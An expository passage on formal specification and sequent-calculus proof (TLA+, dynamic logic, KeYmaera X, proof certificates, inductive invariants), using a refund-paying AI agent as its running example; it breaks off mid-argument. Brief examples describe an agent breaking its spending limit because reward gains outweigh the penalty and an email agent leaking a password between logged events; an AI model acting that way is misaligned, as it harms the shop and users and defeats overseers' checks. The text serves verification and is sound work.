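# Formal specification languages and sequent-calculus logics for constraining the behaviour of AI systems

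## What a formal specification is and what it is checked against

A formal specification is a formula or set of formulas stating which behaviours of a system are permitted. The formulas are written in a logic, a language with exact rules for what counts as a formula and when a formula is true. Engineers have written such specifications for processors, operating-system kernels and underground trains for decades. In the last two years, researchers have begun to write them for AI agents built on language models. These agents are programs in which the language model chooses an action, such as sending an email or paying out money, and then carries it out.

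Once "permitted" has a fixed meaning, whether a system does only what is permitted becomes a mathematical question that a person or a program can answer by calculation. The calculation is about a model, which is a mathematical description of the system and its surroundings, over which formulas are true or false. Any proof about a real system depends on such a model, and many of the problems with formal specification arise where the model differs from the system.

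### States, transitions and traces

A state is an assignment of values to all the model's variables at one moment. A transition is a step from one state to the next, and a trace is the sequence of states in one run of the system. In *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, Pnueli (1977) described a system with little more than a set of states, a starting state, and a relation between each state and its possible successors. A state may have several successors, so one system usually has many traces. Some models record events, such as an approval or a payment, instead of states, but the difference is often small. For example, in *A High-Level View of TLA+*, an introduction to the specification language he designed, Lamport represents an event as a pair of consecutive states.

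Suppose, for example, that an agent handles refunds for a shop. The shop sets a fixed limit L, which is 0 or more, on the total the agent may pay out. The variable R is the amount the agent has paid, and the variable P is the amount it has approved but not yet paid. Both start at 0 and change as the agent works. The agent has two actions.

- Approve: the agent picks an amount a above 0. It may do this only if R + P + a ≤ L. The step adds a to P.
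- Pay: the step adds P to R and sets P to 0.

In the notation of TLA+ a prime marks the value of a variable after the step. With ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or" and ∃ for "there is", the whole system fits in four lines:

```
Init     R = 0 ∧ P = 0
Approve  ∃a (a > 0 ∧ R + P + a ≤ L ∧ P′ = P + a ∧ R′ = R)
Pay      R′ = R + P ∧ P′ = 0
Next     Approve ∨ Pay
```

A trace is permitted if its first state satisfies Init and each of its steps satisfies Next. Lamport (2006) specifies an invoicing system in this way in *TLA+*, a chapter in a handbook of specification methods. An order moves from "pending" to "invoiced" only if there is enough stock of every product in it, and the same step subtracts those products from the stock.

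Here is a permitted trace for L = 500:

| Step | Check | R | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | | 0 | 0 |
| approve 200 | 0 + 0 + 200 ≤ 500 | 0 | 200 |
| approve 250 | 0 + 200 + 250 ≤ 500 | 0 | 450 |
| pay | | 450 | 0 |
| approve 50 | 450 + 0 + 50 ≤ 500 | 450 | 50 |
| pay | | 500 | 0 |

And a forbidden one:

| Step | Check | R | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | | 0 | 0 |
| approve 300 | 0 + 0 + 300 ≤ 500 | 0 | 300 |
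| approve 250 | 0 + 300 + 250 = 550, over the limit | 0 | 550 |
| pay | | 550 | 0 |

The forbidden trace first violates the specification at the second approval, before the shop has paid out any money. The Pay step that follows is valid on its own.

At the end of the permitted trace, the agent can't approve anything more. It can still "pay", but P is 0, so the payment changes nothing. Lamport calls a step that changes no variables a stuttering step. He argues that no specification should be able to forbid stuttering steps, because nobody could observe them. Allowing them also lets him treat all traces as infinite, since a run that stops can be represented as a trace that repeats its last state forever.

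The four lines specify which steps are allowed but don't require any step to happen. An agent that approves 200 and never pays it out satisfies them, and so does an agent that never does anything. Lamport distinguishes errors of commission, where a system does something wrong, from errors of omission, where it fails to do something, and reports that errors of commission are more numerous and harder to find in practice. Catching an error of omission requires an extra condition that a possible step eventually occurs. Expressing such conditions is one use of temporal logic.

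### Why a set of traces

*Formal specs as sets of behaviors* (2025), a post on the software blog Surfing Complexity, calls for a way to decide whether any given behaviour is correct. For example, after a counter is incremented once, a reading of 1 is correct and a reading of 4 is a bug. The simplest mathematical object that can make this distinction is a set containing all the correct behaviours and no others. Checking a behaviour then means checking whether it is in the set.

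A list of permitted states cannot express "authenticate the customer before paying" unless the state includes a variable that records authentication, because the same amounts in R and P can arise with or without it. A function from inputs to final results cannot describe a program that is meant to keep running. Pnueli complained that the classical work on program correctness dealt only with programs that have a beginning and an end, and so ignored operating systems and similar programs, which do not normally halt. A refund agent that serves customers all year also has no final result.

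A system meets its specification when every trace of the system is in the permitted set. Two requirements together permit the traces that lie in both sets. In TLA+, a formula stands for the set of traces that satisfy it, so requirements are combined by conjunction, and a system implements a specification when the system's formula implies the specification's. TLA+ makes no formal distinction between a system description and a property, so the refund rules can serve as either. A programmer writing the agent's code uses them as the specification, and the code should produce no trace outside them. Someone checking whether R ever exceeds L uses them as the model, with "R ≤ L in every state" as the specification.

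If "permitted" means belonging to a set of traces, whether a trace is permitted depends on that trace alone. Such a specification therefore cannot require that 99% of runs end well, which is Lamport's example of something TLA+ cannot assert.

### Formulas, truth and proof

Logicians distinguish between how to write a formula, when it is true, and how to prove it, though people conflate these in ordinary speech.

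Syntax specifies how formulas are written. The smallest formulas are atoms, basic statements such as "R ≤ 500" or "the customer is authenticated", and connectives such as "not", "and" and "if … then" build larger formulas from them. Suppose a shop's policy allows a refund when "the item is faulty and the customer has a receipt or a manager has agreed". This can be read in two ways, and only one of them allows a refund for an item with no fault when a manager has agreed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Classical Logic* (2000) calls this kind of ambiguity, where one sentence parses in two ways, amphiboly. Its formal language removes amphiboly by requiring parentheses, so whoever formalises the policy has to choose one reading.

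Semantics defines what it means for a formula to be true in a model. M ⊨ φ means that the model M satisfies the formula φ. Let M be the refund system with L = 500. A short argument about invariants proves that "R ≤ 500 in every state" is true in M. "P ≤ 400 in every state" is false in M because P reaches 450 in the permitted trace above.

The expression Γ ⊢ φ means that one can derive φ from the assumptions Γ using rules that depend only on the shape of formulas. Semantics already fixes what is true, but Pratt (1976), in *Semantical Considerations on Floyd-Hoare Logic*, gave a reason to use proofs as well. He considered the definition of truth plausible and doubted that a simpler rigorous one existed, but evaluating a formula directly from it may require working through infinitely many states or transitions. A proof is a finite text that a program can check line by line.

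If L is 500 and all amounts are whole euros, the refund system can reach exactly 125,751 states, one for each pair of whole numbers R and P with a sum of at most 500, and a computer can check them all. This is called model checking. *Logic-Based Specification Languages for Intelligent Software Agents* (Mascardi, Martelli and Sterling, 2003) presents model checking and deduction from axioms as the two ways to verify a system. If L is left open, so that the claim covers every shop and every limit, a proof is necessary because there are infinitely many states to check.

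A proof system is sound if everything it proves is true in every model considered, and complete if it proves everything that is true in every model considered. Unsoundness is the more serious failing for safety, because an unsound system can prove something false, while an incomplete one only fails to prove some true statements.

The logics for specifying and checking programs developed over about forty years. In the mid-1930s the German logician Gerhard Gentzen introduced the sequent, written Γ ⊢ Δ and read as "if everything in Γ holds, something in Δ holds", and a calculus for deriving sequents from one another. In 1969 Hoare's *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, building on Robert Floyd's work with flowcharts, gave axioms and rules for statements of the form φ{α}ψ, which means that if φ is true before the program α starts, and α finishes, then ψ is true when it does. Pratt then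 treated a program as a set of transitions and put programs inside formulas, so that [α]φ is true in a state when every transition of α from that state leads to one where φ holds. This became dynamic logic, which *A Proof-Checker for Dynamic Logic* (Litvintchouk and Pratt, 1977) describes as subsuming the logics of Floyd and Hoare. In the same year Pnueli adapted a logic of tenses to programs that run without end, mainly to express claims that something always holds or that one situation eventually follows another. Logic-based languages were used for software agents well before language models existed. A 2003 survey by Mascardi and colleagues compared six executable ones on a single example, an agent that sells oranges for between 1 and 2 euros and accepts, refuses or haggles according to price and stock.

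### What an agent's specification consists of

An agent built on a language model is harder to describe than one that follows written rules. In *Agents as Software*, Barke and Murali (2026) point out that its "program" is scattered across prompts, tools, memories and workflows, some of which the agent rewrites as it runs. They divide the task of specifying an agent into three parts: an abstract model of what the agent does, a logic whose formulas are true or false over that model, and a vocabulary of atoms from the domain.

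For the model they propose a log of events. The refund agent's log might contain entries for authenticating a customer, approving an amount and paying, and anyone can recover R and P from it by adding up. The designer's choice of events has consequences, since two agents with the same log satisfy the same formulas whatever else they do. Barke and Murali's illustration is an email agent under a rule that it may reply to a sender after reading the sender's message. If the log contains only reading and sending, the agent can leak a password in between and break no rule. One remedy is to forbid everything that the model does not list, which catches the leak only if the enforcing system can see actions outside the list. (A designer also has to say exactly how a run becomes a log, because one run can yield two logs with different verdicts.)

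A specification has to omit some things, and much of what it omits is harmless. Lamport compares a specification to a map, because a driver going from Amarillo to Houston and a prospector looking for helium want different maps of Texas. The refund system's specification leaves out who the customer is and whether the goods came back, so it can answer questions about totals but not about fraud.

Barke and Murali argue that the benefit of using a logic comes from its algorithms, and depends on how far deduction can be automated, how much computation it takes to decide whether a formula holds, and how well specifications combine. They consider English sufficient for conveying a property, and a program sufficient for checking one when the method of checking is already known.

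Arithmetic atoms are easy to evaluate. "R + P + a ≤ L" has one value in each state for each amount a, and a line of code can compute it. "The customer is authenticated" needs a trustworthy record. "The item arrived damaged" may need a language model to look at a photograph, and the model can make mistakes. Barke and Murali describe such predicates as easy to evaluate but difficult to trust, and know of no general framework for reasoning with them. If the model is wrong, a valid proof can still permit a refund for an undamaged item.

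### Tests, prompts and reward functions

Most developers constrain agents by other means, such as testing. If a programmer writes the refund agent's limit check as R + a ≤ L, forgetting P, the code will still pass a test that approves 200, pays it, approves 300 and pays it. It will also pass every other test that pays each approval before making the next, because P is then 0 whenever the agent checks the limit. Approving 300 and then 250 before paying either produces the forbidden trace. In 1969 Hoare described programmers who try a program on a reasonably wide range of cases and then believe that it will always work. A specification also covers the cases that nobody thought to try. However, tests run the real code. Lamport, who thinks testing is a poor way to find fundamental design errors, grants that a precise model does nothing to prevent coding errors.

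A prompt containing the sentence "never refund more than 500 in total" differs from the formula because it is an input to the agent, and so part of the system being checked. Its effect depends on how the language model handles it. The sentence also leaves open whether "in total" covers money that the agent has approved but not paid, which is the point the faulty check got wrong. Barke and Murali give the instruction "resolve the issue" as an example of a prompt that doesn't specify what evidence is enough, which tools the agent may use or what needs approval. They also describe a prompt that tells the agent to issue refunds even though none of its tools can show whether the returned item has arrived, a mismatch that rewording the prompt would not fix.

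A reward function assigns numbers to what an agent does, and training adjusts the agent to collect more reward. Gains can therefore offset penalties. If the designers give 1 point for each satisfied customer and subtract 10 for breaking the limit, an agent that breaks it once to satisfy eleven more customers comes out a point ahead. A specification forbids that trace regardless of how many customers were satisfied. The designers could raise the penalty until no gain outweighs it, but training would still only make violations rarer, and finding out whether any remain would take a separate check. However, a reward function can rank behaviours that a specification merely permits. The refund rules, for example, permit both an agent that pays every deserving customer and one that pays nobody.

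## How a proof is built in the sequent calculus

We need a proof to show that the refund agent never overspends, whatever the limit L. In the sequent calculus, a proof is a tree of sequents with the claim at its root. In *Lecture Notes on Truth & Proof*, Platzer (2013) treats the two sides of a sequent Γ ⊢ Δ as finite sets of formulas, and the sequent as meaning that if every formula in Γ is true, then at least one formula in Δ is true. A comma therefore means "and" on the left and "or" on the right. An empty left side counts as true and an empty right side as false, so ⊢ φ means the same as φ, and the bare sequent ⊢ is false.

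The previous section used Γ ⊢ φ to mean that φ can be derived from Γ. Here the sequent is the statement to prove, and it may have no proof. It is false in a state exactly when every formula on the left is true and every formula on the right is false.

### The rules

Each rule replaces a goal with one or two new goals. If the new goals are valid, meaning true in every state, so is the old one.

| Rule | Goal | New goals |
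|---|---|---|
| ∧ left | Γ, φ ∧ ψ ⊢ Δ | Γ, φ, ψ ⊢ Δ |
| ∧ right | Γ ⊢ φ ∧ ψ, Δ | Γ ⊢ φ, Δ and Γ ⊢ ψ, Δ |
| ∨ left | Γ, φ ∨ ψ ⊢ Δ | Γ, φ ⊢ Δ and Γ, ψ ⊢ Δ |
| ∨ right | Γ ⊢ φ ∨ ψ, Δ | Γ ⊢ φ, ψ, Δ |
| ¬ left | Γ, ¬φ ⊢ Δ | Γ ⊢ φ, Δ |
| ¬ right | Γ ⊢ ¬φ, Δ | Γ, φ ⊢ Δ |
| → left | Γ, φ → ψ ⊢ Δ | Γ ⊢ φ, Δ and Γ, ψ ⊢ Δ |
| → right | Γ ⊢ φ → ψ, Δ | Γ, φ ⊢ ψ, Δ |
| ∀ left | Γ, ∀x φ(x) ⊢ Δ | Γ, φ(t), ∀x φ(x) ⊢ Δ, for any term t |
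| ∀ right | Γ ⊢ ∀x φ(x), Δ | Γ ⊢ φ(c), Δ, with c new |
| ∃ left | Γ, ∃x φ(x) ⊢ Δ | Γ, φ(c) ⊢ Δ, with c new |
| ∃ right | Γ ⊢ ∃x φ(x), Δ | Γ ⊢ φ(t), ∃x φ(x), Δ, for any term t |

A branch closes when the same formula appears on both sides of the sequent, as in Γ, φ ⊢ φ, Δ. This is the axiom of the calculus, so it needs no further proof.

Most of the rules are familiar from ordinary argument. The ∨ left rule is proof by cases. To prove a conclusion from "φ or ψ", one has to prove it from φ and also from ψ. The → left rule also splits into cases, because an implication is true if its condition is false or its consequence is true. A weakening rule drops a formula from either side of the sequent.

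To prove that something holds for all x, a mathematician says "let c be arbitrary" and proves it for c. This works only if c is arbitrary, so the course sheet *Overview Sequent Calculus Rules* requires that c does not occur anywhere on the current branch of the proof. Without that condition, one could start from "customer 17 is authenticated", choose 17 as the arbitrary customer, close the branch with the axiom and conclude that all customers are authenticated. With a new constant c, the goal becomes authenticated(17) ⊢ authenticated(c), which doesn't close.

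A slightly longer example, with the same logical form as one in Platzer's lecture slides *Sequent Calculus*, shows how the quantifier rules interact. Suppose that one manager can approve every refund. Then for every refund there is a manager who can approve it:

```
∃y ∀x can(y,x) ⊢ ∀x ∃y can(y,x)       ∀ right, new refund s
∃y ∀x can(y,x) ⊢ ∃y can(y,s)          ∃ left, new manager m
∀x can(m,x) ⊢ ∃y can(y,s)             ∀ left with s, ∃ right with m
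can(m,s), … ⊢ can(m,s), …             axiom
```

The converse is false, since each refund might need a different manager. Anyone trying to prove it must first name a manager m₁. The ∀ right rule then introduces a new refund s, and the assumption supplies a manager for s, but the ∃ left rule requires another new name, m₂. The branch now has can(m₂,s) on the left and can(m₁,s) on the right, which don't match. Trying again with m₂ produces another refund and a third manager, and so on forever.

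### Searching from the goal

Textbooks draw the proof tree with the goal at the bottom, so logicians speak of searching upwards. A search that started from the axioms would have to choose among infinitely many true sequents without knowing which ones help. When the search starts from the goal, the outermost connective of each formula determines which rule applies. Every propositional rule removes one connective, so only atoms remain after finitely many steps. Once every branch has closed, reading the tree downwards from the axioms shows that the goal is valid, because the axioms are valid and each rule guarantees that if its new goals are valid, so is the old one.

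Suppose the refund agent works under the rule (authenticated ∧ confirmed) → may_refund, and the customer is authenticated and has confirmed the request. The derivation below shortens the atoms to auth, conf and may. It puts the goal on the first line and indents the new goals under it. *Mathematical Language* (Abrial, 2007) uses this layout for Event-B, a method for developing systems by stepwise refinement.

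```
(auth ∧ conf) → may, auth, conf ⊢ may      → left
    auth, conf ⊢ auth ∧ conf, may          ∧ right
        auth, conf ⊢ auth, may             axiom
        auth, conf ⊢ conf, may             axiom
    may, auth, conf ⊢ may                  axiom
```

The → left rule creates two goals. One goal is to prove the condition of the implication from the assumptions, and ∧ right splits that condition into its two parts. The other goal already has may_refund on the left. All three branches close, so the permission follows.

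Now drop the assumption that the customer has confirmed:

```
(auth ∧ conf) → may, auth ⊢ may            → left
    auth ⊢ auth ∧ conf, may                ∧ right
        auth ⊢ auth, may                   axiom
        auth ⊢ conf, may                   open
    may, auth ⊢ may                        axiom
```

On the open branch, no atom appears on both sides and no rule applies. Making the atom on the left true and the atoms on the right false gives a countermodel to the original goal, in which authenticated is true while confirmed and may_refund are false. In this state, the customer is authenticated and the implication holds because its condition is false, but the agent has no permission to refund.

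We can read off a countermodel in this way because the propositional rules in the table preserve falsity as well as validity. Any state that makes one of the new goals false also makes the old goal false. The search therefore ends with either a proof or a countermodel for every propositional goal. Weakening doesn't preserve falsity, since discarding a needed assumption can make the new goal false in a state where the old one was true.

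The same method reveals a gap in the policy. An author who expects the rule to forbid refunds without confirmation might try to derive ¬may_refund from the rule, authenticated and ¬confirmed. A branch stays open with authenticated and may_refund on the left and confirmed on the right. In that state, the agent may refund an unconfirmed request without violating the rule, because the rule makes authentication and confirmation sufficient for permission but not necessary. To exclude the state, the author has to add the converse, may_refund → (authenticated ∧ confirmed).

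The guarantee is weaker with quantifiers. Platzer's slides state that the sequent calculus for first-order logic is sound and complete, so every valid formula has a proof. But ∀ left and ∃ right keep their formula for reuse, since one instance may not be enough. The search for a proof of an invalid formula can therefore continue forever, as it did with the managers. No algorithm can avoid this in general, because first-order validity is undecidable.

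### Lemmas and the cut rule

Mathematicians rarely prove a theorem using only the formulas in its statement. Abrial's example is the proof that √2 is irrational, which uses the lemma that a natural number is even whenever its square is even. In the sequent calculus, the cut rule introduces such a lemma. To prove Γ ⊢ Δ, one chooses any formula φ and proves both Γ ⊢ φ, Δ and Γ, φ ⊢ Δ. The first goal establishes the lemma and the second uses it.

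Cut is awkward for automatic search because φ can be any formula, and nothing in the goal indicates which one to try. Gentzen's main theorem about the calculus, which nLab's *Sequent calculus* summarises, is that cut is unnecessary, because a procedure can turn any derivation with cuts into a cut-free derivation of the same sequent.

The procedure replaces each cut with cuts on smaller formulas. Suppose the lemma is φ ∧ ψ, its proof ends with ∧ right, and the proof that uses it ends with ∧ left. The first proof then contains proofs of φ and of ψ, and the second contains a proof that uses φ and ψ as separate assumptions. A cut on φ and a cut on ψ can therefore replace the cut on φ ∧ ψ. If the last rule in either proof worked on a formula other than the lemma, the procedure moves the cut further up the tree. A cut that reaches an axiom disappears.

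One consequence is consistency. Suppose that the calculus could prove both φ and ¬φ. Two cuts would then give a proof of the bare sequent ⊢, which is false:

1. The sequent ¬φ, φ ⊢ has a proof, by ¬ left and the axiom.
2. A cut with ⊢ ¬φ turns it into φ ⊢.
3. A cut with ⊢ φ turns that into ⊢.

If the empty sequent ⊢ had a proof, then by Gentzen's theorem it would also have a proof without cut. But the axiom and every rule other than cut have at least one formula in their conclusion, so no cut-free proof can end in ⊢. The calculus is therefore consistent.

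The other consequence is the subformula property, which means that every formula in a cut-free proof is part of a formula in the sequent at the proof's root. Instances of a quantified formula count as parts of it. A search without cut therefore never has to invent a formula, although it may still have to find the right term for a quantifier. Not all reasoning about programs has this advantage. Heath and Miller (2018) point out in *A proof theory for model checking* that proofs by induction can lack the subformula property even without cut, because the induction rule needs an invariant that may not appear in the goal.

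Eliminating cuts can make proofs enormously longer. Suppose a proof uses a lemma twice, that lemma's proof uses a second lemma twice, and so on through twenty lemmas. With cut, each lemma is proved once, but without it every use needs its own copy of the proof, so the last lemma's proof appears 2²⁰ times, more than a million. In first-order logic, the worst cases are far longer still. Logicians have known since the late 1970s of families of theorems with fairly short proofs whose shortest cut-free proofs grow like a tower of exponentials (2 to the power 2 to the power 2, and so on) that gets taller with each theorem. Platzer notes that practical applications don't need cuts in theory but use them for efficiency, for example to simplify arithmetic. Provers therefore tend to search without cut and let the user or a special procedure suggest lemmas.

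### Hilbert systems and natural deduction

A Hilbert system has many axioms and very few rules, often only modus ponens, which derives ψ from φ and φ → ψ. It is easy to describe and check but hard to use. In a common version, the usual proof of φ → φ takes five lines and includes the formula φ → ((φ → φ) → φ). In the sequent calculus, the proof uses only the axiom and one application of → right. Searching backwards in a Hilbert system is difficult because proving ψ by modus ponens requires guessing φ, just as using cut requires guessing a lemma.

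Natural deduction, which Gentzen also developed, is closer to how people argue. It has rules that introduce a connective and rules that eliminate one. For instance, one elimination rule concludes φ from φ ∧ ψ. Working backwards with that rule has the same drawback, because proving φ requires finding some ψ for which φ ∧ ψ has a proof. The sequent calculus replaces elimination rules with left rules, which take apart an assumption that is already present. According to nLab, every rule becomes an introduction rule on one side or the other, so working backwards makes the sequent simpler.

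The boundary between sequent calculus and natural deduction is not sharp. Abrial's sequents for Event-B have any number of hypotheses but exactly one goal, and several of his rules are elimination rules in the style of natural deduction. His three basic rules are the axiom, weakening and cut.

### Why provers use sequents

Checking a specification usually produces claims of the form "under these assumptions, this holds", which are sequents. Event-B tools generate such claims for each refinement step. PVS, a general-purpose prover from SRI International, shows each goal as a sequent, with the assumptions above a line and the possible conclusions below it. KeY, a prover for Java programs, and its descendant KeYmaera, for systems that combine computer control with physical motion, also build proofs from sequents. Both use forms of dynamic logic, so they have rules for programs as well. For example,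 to prove that φ holds after every run of a program that does either α or β, it is enough to prove [α]φ and [β]φ separately.

A person can also see from an unfinished sequent proof where to help. Mitsch and Platzer (2020), in *A Retrospective on Developing Hybrid System Provers in the KeYmaera Family*, report that users of KeYmaera particularly liked being able to stop the automatic search, see how far it had got, go back to an earlier step, fix the problem by hand and restart the search. But novices often lost track of how the many automatically created goals related to the original one.

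Weakening is also useful in practice because it removes irrelevant assumptions, which can greatly slow down arithmetic. A goal such as R + P ≤ L, P ≥ 0 ⊢ R ≤ L is true but is not an instance of the axiom, so provers pass it to a separate procedure for arithmetic. For real numbers, such a procedure can remove the quantifiers from any formula, turning "there is an x with ax + b = 0" into "a ≠ 0 or b = 0". Mitsch and Platzer write that one extra formula can make the difference between getting an answer within a second and getting none within a day.

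### KeYmaera X and the small kernel

A bug in a prover can make it accept a false theorem. According to Mitsch and Platzer, the part of KeYmaera where such a bug was possible had about 136,000 lines of code and more than 2,000 rule descriptions, which Java code matched against formulas. The matching code automatically carried a goal's other assumptions into the new goals. This is convenient and sound for the rules in the table above, but it would have been unsound for loops.

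Suppose a loop pays out 1 euro in each round, and the total paid out, R, starts at 0. A proof about the loop has to show that an arbitrary round preserves some condition. If the prover kept the assumption R = 0 for that round, it could show that R ≤ 1 afterwards, and would then wrongly accept that R ≤ 1 after any number of rounds. KeYmaera's developers prevented this with an operator that removes outdated information about the variables the loop changes. Implementing the operator took 788 lines of complex Java.

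Its successor, KeYmaera X, has a much smaller trusted part. Fulton, Mitsch and colleagues (2015), in *KeYmaera X*, describe a kernel, the only part of the program that can create theorems, of about 1,700 lines. By 2020 it had about 2,000. The kernel is essentially a Hilbert system. Its axioms are ordinary formulas, such as

[a ∪ b]P ↔ [a]P ∧ [b]P

where a ∪ b is the program that does either a or b. A rule called uniform substitution replaces the symbols a, b and P with actual programs and formulas, and checks that the replacement is safe. With "approve" for a, "pay" for b and R + P ≤ L for P, the axiom reduces a claim about any single step of the refund agent to one claim about approving and one about paying.

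Proving anything directly in such a kernel would be tedious, so KeYmaera X offers sequent rules on top of it. Most are tactics, small programs that combine axioms to reproduce a familiar rule. A faulty tactic can fail or waste time, but it can't produce a false theorem, because the kernel checks every step. Platzer (2018), in *A Uniform Substitution Calculus for Differential Dynamic Logic*, accepts that one step for the user may require several axioms, but argues that a simpler core justifies this. The one exception is the propositional sequent rules, which the designers put in the kernel for speed, although Fulton and colleagues say that in theory they could have left them out.

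The user works with sequents. For example, *ARCH-COMP25 Hybrid Systems Theorem Proving* (Mitsch et al., 2025), a report on a competition between provers, includes a proof script showing that a braking car never rolls backwards. The script begins with the → right rule and then applies the loop rule with the invariant v ≥ 0.

The smaller kernel has drawbacks. Mitsch and Platzer report that the tactics in KeYmaera X are less efficient than the proof search in KeYmaera, and that interrupting an automatic proof to help by hand has become harder. The line counts also leave out software the user has to trust, including the external programs KeYmaera X uses for real arithmetic and the programming language Scala. Fulton and colleagues partly address the reliance on external programs by storing each arithmetic fact as a lemma, so that a user can check it again with a different program.

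### Turning a model checker's evidence into a proof

Model checking began as an alternative to proofs, but Heath and Miller show that much of what a model checker finds is a sequent proof in another form. The simplest case is a path. Define path(x, z) to hold if the system can go from x to z in one step, or if there is a state y such that it can go from x to y in one step and path(y, z) holds. In the refund system with L = 500, write a state as the pair (R, P). A model checker that refutes "P never exceeds 400" might return the trace (0, 0), (0, 200), (0, 450). The corresponding proof is:

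```
⊢ path((0,0), (0,450))            second case, ∃ right with (0,200)
    ⊢ step((0,0), (0,200))        approve 200: 0 + 0 + 200 ≤ 500
    ⊢ path((0,200), (0,450))      first case
        ⊢ step((0,200), (0,450))  approve 250: 0 + 200 + 250 ≤ 500
```

The model checker had to search for the intermediate state, but the proof uses it directly as the witness for the ∃ right rule, which leaves only arithmetic to check.

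A winning strategy in a game can be written as a branching proof. Heath and Miller define a position as winning for a player if, for every move by the opponent, the player has a reply that leads to another winning position. The ∀ right and → right rules create a branch for every move by the opponent. On each branch, the player's reply is the witness for ∃ right, and these witnesses together make up the strategy. Suppose three coins lie on a table, the players take turns removing one or two, and a player who can't move loses. If the opponent starts, the proof has two branches. On one the opponent takes one coin and the player takes two, and on the other the opponent takes two and the player takes one. Both branches close because the opponent has no move left.

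Model checkers also keep tables of facts they have established, to avoid repeating work. Heath and Miller convert such a table into a series of cuts, in which each entry becomes a lemma that later parts of the proof can use any number of times.

A proof certificate is a record from which another program can check a claim. The checker doesn't need to repeat the search or rely on the program that carried it out being correct, and it can be far simpler than that program. For the path above, the certificate could consist of three states, from which the checker reconstructs the proof. The certificate could come from a language model or a model checker, since a wrong one would fail the check. The user still has to trust the checker and the formulas that define the system and the claim. Fulton and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for an object inside KeYmaera X which records that a conclusion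 follows from certain premises. Only the kernel can create such an object, and other parts of the program can only read it.

Heath and Miller defined certificates for claims that a state is reachable and for claims that it is not. The second kind is harder to produce, because no single path can show that a state is unreachable. In one of their examples, the system can go from b to c and from c back to b, and the proof must show that it can't get from c to a. Exploring the steps one by one loops between c and b forever. The proof succeeds once it uses the set {b, c}, which contains the starting state c, does not contain a, and has no step leading out of it.

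## Invariants and the proof that a program keeps them

If a set of states contains the starting state and no step leads out of it, it contains every state the system can reach. For the refund agent with an arbitrary limit L, this set is infinite and can't be listed, but a short formula can describe it. A formula that describes such a set is called an inductive invariant. Proving that no step leads out of the set requires rules for programs as well as for logical connectives, and dynamic logic has both.

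### Programs inside formulas

*Dynamic Logic*, by Harel, Kozen and Tiuryn, describes the system as a blend of first-order logic, modal logic (the logic of necessity and possibility) and the algebra of regular events, which builds large programs out of small ones. The formula [α]φ is true in a state if φ holds after every run of α from there, and ⟨α⟩φ is true if φ holds after at least one. Either can define the other, since ⟨α⟩φ is equivalent to ¬[α]¬φ.

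| Program | Effect | Axiom |
|---|---|---|
| x := e | gives x the value of e | [x := e]φ(x) ↔ φ(e) |
| x := ∗ | gives x an arbitrary value | [x := ∗]φ(x) ↔ ∀x φ(x) |
| ?ψ (test) | continues if ψ is true, otherwise has no run | [?ψ]φ ↔ (ψ → φ) |
| α ∪ β (choice) | runs α or β | [α ∪ β]φ ↔ [α]φ ∧ [β]φ |
| α ; β (sequence) | runs α, then β | [α ; β]φ ↔ [α][β]φ |
| α∗ (repetition) | runs α any number of times, or not at all | [α∗]φ ↔ φ ∧ [α][α∗]φ |

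These pieces are enough for ordinary code. "If B then α else β" is (?B ; α) ∪ (?¬B ; β), and "while B do α" is (?B ; α)∗ ; ?¬B, where the last test removes the runs that stop too early. The refund agent becomes:

```
approve   a := ∗ ; ?(a > 0 ∧ R + P + a ≤ L) ; P := P + a
pay       R := R + P ; P := 0
agent     (approve ∪ pay)∗
```

In TLA+, R and P change in a single step, but here the two assignments in "pay" run one after the other. If they ran in the opposite order, P := 0 would erase the debt before the agent had paid it.

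If L = 500, R = 450 and P = 0, then [approve] P ≤ 50 is true, because no approval can exceed the remaining 50 euros, and ⟨approve⟩ P = 50 is true, because one possible approval uses all of it. Once R reaches 500, "approve" has no runs, so every formula [approve]φ is true, even [approve] P = 1,000,000, and every ⟨approve⟩φ is false. A proof of a box formula therefore never establishes the liveness property that any customer gets a refund.

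A Hoare triple, now usually written {pre} α {post}, is the formula pre → [α]post. For example, {R + P ≤ L} pay {R ≤ L} becomes R + P ≤ L → [pay] R ≤ L. Apt and Olderog point out in *Fifty Years of Hoare's Logic* (2019) that Hoare's logic has no way to negate or combine triples. In dynamic logic, the negation of [α]φ is ⟨α⟩¬φ, which means that some run of α ends with φ false. Dynamic logic also allows formulas that mix the two operators, such as [approve]⟨pay⟩ P = 0, which means that after any approval, a payment can clear the debt.

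The assignment rule is the easiest of these to get wrong. A proof of a claim about x := e can't simply add x = e to the assumptions, because x would then stand for both the value before the assignment and the value after it. Carnegie Mellon University's *Propositional Logic and Proof* (2024), the start of a set of lecture notes by Frank Pfenning, gives an example. The claim x = 2 ⊢ [x := 1] x = 3 is false, but adding x = 1 to the assumptions gives x = 2, x = 1 ⊢ x = 3, which is valid because x can't be both 2 and 1. Pfenning's rule avoids this by giving the new value a fresh name, x′. The axiom in the table instead substitutes 1 for x in x = 3, so the claim becomes x = 2 ⊢ 1 = 3, which is false, as it should be.

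### Invariants that steps do not preserve

The claim about the refund agent is that R ≤ L in every reachable state:

```
L ≥ 0, R = 0, P = 0 ⊢ [(approve ∪ pay)∗] R ≤ L
```

All the axioms except the one for repetition replace a program with smaller ones. The repetition axiom only unwinds one round of the loop and leaves the same loop behind it. Platzer, in *Proving Loop Properties*, counts 11 unwindings for a loop of 10 rounds and 10,001 for one of 10,000. The refund agent may run for any number of rounds, so unwinding never finishes and the proof needs induction.

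An invariant is a condition that holds in every reachable state. An inductive invariant holds at the start, and every step from a state that satisfies it leads to another state that satisfies it. This includes steps from states that the system can never reach.

R ≤ L is an invariant of the refund agent, but it is not inductive. With L = 500, the state R = 450 and P = 100 satisfies R ≤ L, and "pay" leads from it to R = 550. The agent can never have R = 450 and P = 100, because "pay" always leaves P at 0 and "approve" would have blocked a total of 550. But R ≤ L doesn't contain this information, so an induction that assumes only R ≤ L fails.

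Safety rules often have this defect. *Synthesizing Inductive Invariants for Distributed Protocols via IC3 and Large Language Models* (Cao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which several computers vote on whether to commit a transaction. One rule is that no computer aborts unless an abort flag is set. A state where a computer has received an abort signal while the flag is unset satisfies the rule, because the computer hasn't aborted yet. In the next step it aborts with the flag still unset, which breaks the rule. The protocol never enters such a state, since whatever triggers the signal also sets the flag, but the rule doesn't exclude the state because it doesn't mention signals.

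The remedy is to prove something stronger. For the refund agent, let J be the formula

R + P ≤ L ∧ P ≥ 0.

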